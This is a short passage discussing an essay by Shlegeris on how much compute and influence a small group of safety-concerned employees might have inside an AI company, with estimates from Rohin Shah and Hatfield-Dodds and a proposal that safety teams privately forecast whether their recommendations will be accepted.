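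In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, people inside AI companies expected less influence than Shlegeris, an outsider, did. He suggested that the ten worried employees in his imaginary company might get about 3% of its compute. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, thought 0.3% was more likely. Shah also argued that almost every useful safety measure disturbs someone else's work, and Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed. This is weak evidence, because they are only two people discussing a hypothetical case, but they had presumably learned from experience how hard it is to change anything.

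The best test would be for safety staff to write down their expectations before each decision. Suppose a team makes 20 recommendations in a year and gives them, on average, a 60% chance of being accepted. If the company accepts about 12, the team has judged its influence accurately. If it accepts 5, the team has been overestimating its influence, and if it accepts 18, the team could probably have asked for more. The forecasts would have to be private, since an executive who saw a low one might take it as permission to refuse.
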